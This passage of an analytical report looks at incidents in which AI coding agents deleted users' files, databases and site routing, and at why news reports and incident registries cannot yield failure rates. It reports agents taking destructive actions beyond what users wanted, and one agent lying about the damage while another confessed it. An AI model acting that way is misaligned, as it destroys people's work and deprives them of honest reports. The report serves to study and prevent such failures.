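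Whether a loss was permanent depended mainly on whether another copy existed. PocketOS recovered because Railway kept backups in a separate place, and the portal recovered because earlier versions of the code and the site still existed. Gupta and the Claude Code user had no copy of what they lost, and even a highly capable model can't restore a file that was stored only once. Nightly backups limit the lasting harm that even a fairly poor model can do to a project.

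Similar incidents weaken the case against Google's product in particular and strengthen the case against product design in general. In three of the four cases, companies other than Google made the tools. The design choices that mattered there were a hosting company's immediate deletions, a sandbox that didn't cover ordinary Windows, and perhaps Anthropic's automatic switch between models. One complaint does concern Google's own settings. In *Formal Complaint Regarding Deletion of a Critical Project File* (2026), a user of Google's forum who had lost a file said that every setting was unchanged since installation. But the user could have picked a permissive option during installation, so the complaint is weak evidence about the default.

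Railway's new 48-hour delay is the most useful design change in these cases because it gives people time to undo a deletion, regardless of what the model does or what instructions it has received. It wouldn't have helped the portal much, because a wrong routing rule turns visitors away as soon as it goes live.

The cases also show that doing damage and lying about it are separate problems. The September agent destroyed far more than the portal's agent but reported it immediately, perhaps partly because its own script had just logged the deletions. A company could therefore make its agents more honest without making them safer with files, or the reverse.

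### Counts of incidents

Two 2026 studies counted failures systematically. Tang and colleagues searched real sessions for developers' objections to anything from a lost file to an unwanted edit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* sorted 290 reports of mishandled files.

The second study is closer to the incidents here, but it contains only failures, so its percentages alone can't show what makes failure more likely. In 80 of the 290 reports, or 28%, the user had switched on automatic approval. Whether that makes automatic approval dangerous depends on how many sessions use it. If a tenth of all sessions did, they would produce such reports at about 3.4 times the rate of the others. If half did, the rate would be only about 0.4 times as high, and automatic approval would appear to make failures less likely.

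Public registries have the same limitation and others. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on Gupta's case, *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), has an AI-written summary and combines the lost files with a security flaw that could let outsiders steal data. Anyone counting entries would count these two quite different problems as one incident.

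The AI Incident Database has human editors, but it can't serve as a timeline either, because its entry numbers mostly reflect when people submitted and edited the entries. The D: drive case of November 2025 is number 1433, PocketOS is 1469, and the portal is 1673. If the numbers followed the dates of the incidents, there would have been 36 AI incidents of all kinds in five months, then 204 in less than four weeks.

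### Why news and forum posts cannot give a rate

Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many tasks agents completed without trouble, and people rarely post about a login fix that worked. Failures also go unreported. A company may keep quiet for legal reasons, and an individual who had no backup may keep quiet to avoid the kind of replies that the September developer received.

The failures that reach the news are unusual in that they tend to involve a large number and, very often, a confession. Fadilpašić (2026) put both in the headline of *'I broke something'*, about the September case. An agent that deletes 30 files and says nothing is probably more common but much less newsworthy. Confessions are therefore likely to be overrepresented in the table above, and the four cases are a poor basis for estimating how often agents admit their mistakes.

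Growing use makes trends just as hard to interpret. Suppose agents destroy important data once in every million tasks, and people give them 10 million tasks a month, which produces 10 incidents. If use grows tenfold while agents become twice as reliable, there will be 50 incidents a month. Newspapers will reasonably report that the problem is getting worse, even though each task has become safer. These figures are invented, but the real ones could easily follow the same pattern.

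Laboratory tests give failure rates because the testers know how many times they ran each task. But they choose tasks to provoke failures, so a 5% failure rate in a test doesn't mean the agent will fail on one in 20 ordinary requests.

The companies that run agents and hosting services could do much better with the records they already have. Railway, for instance, could now calculate the share of volume deletions that its customers cancel within the 48 hours. That share would include some customers who changed their minds about deletions they ordered themselves. Railway would also need a way to tell agents from ordinary scripts, since by Abdelwahab's account it handled the request that wiped PocketOS's database like any other.
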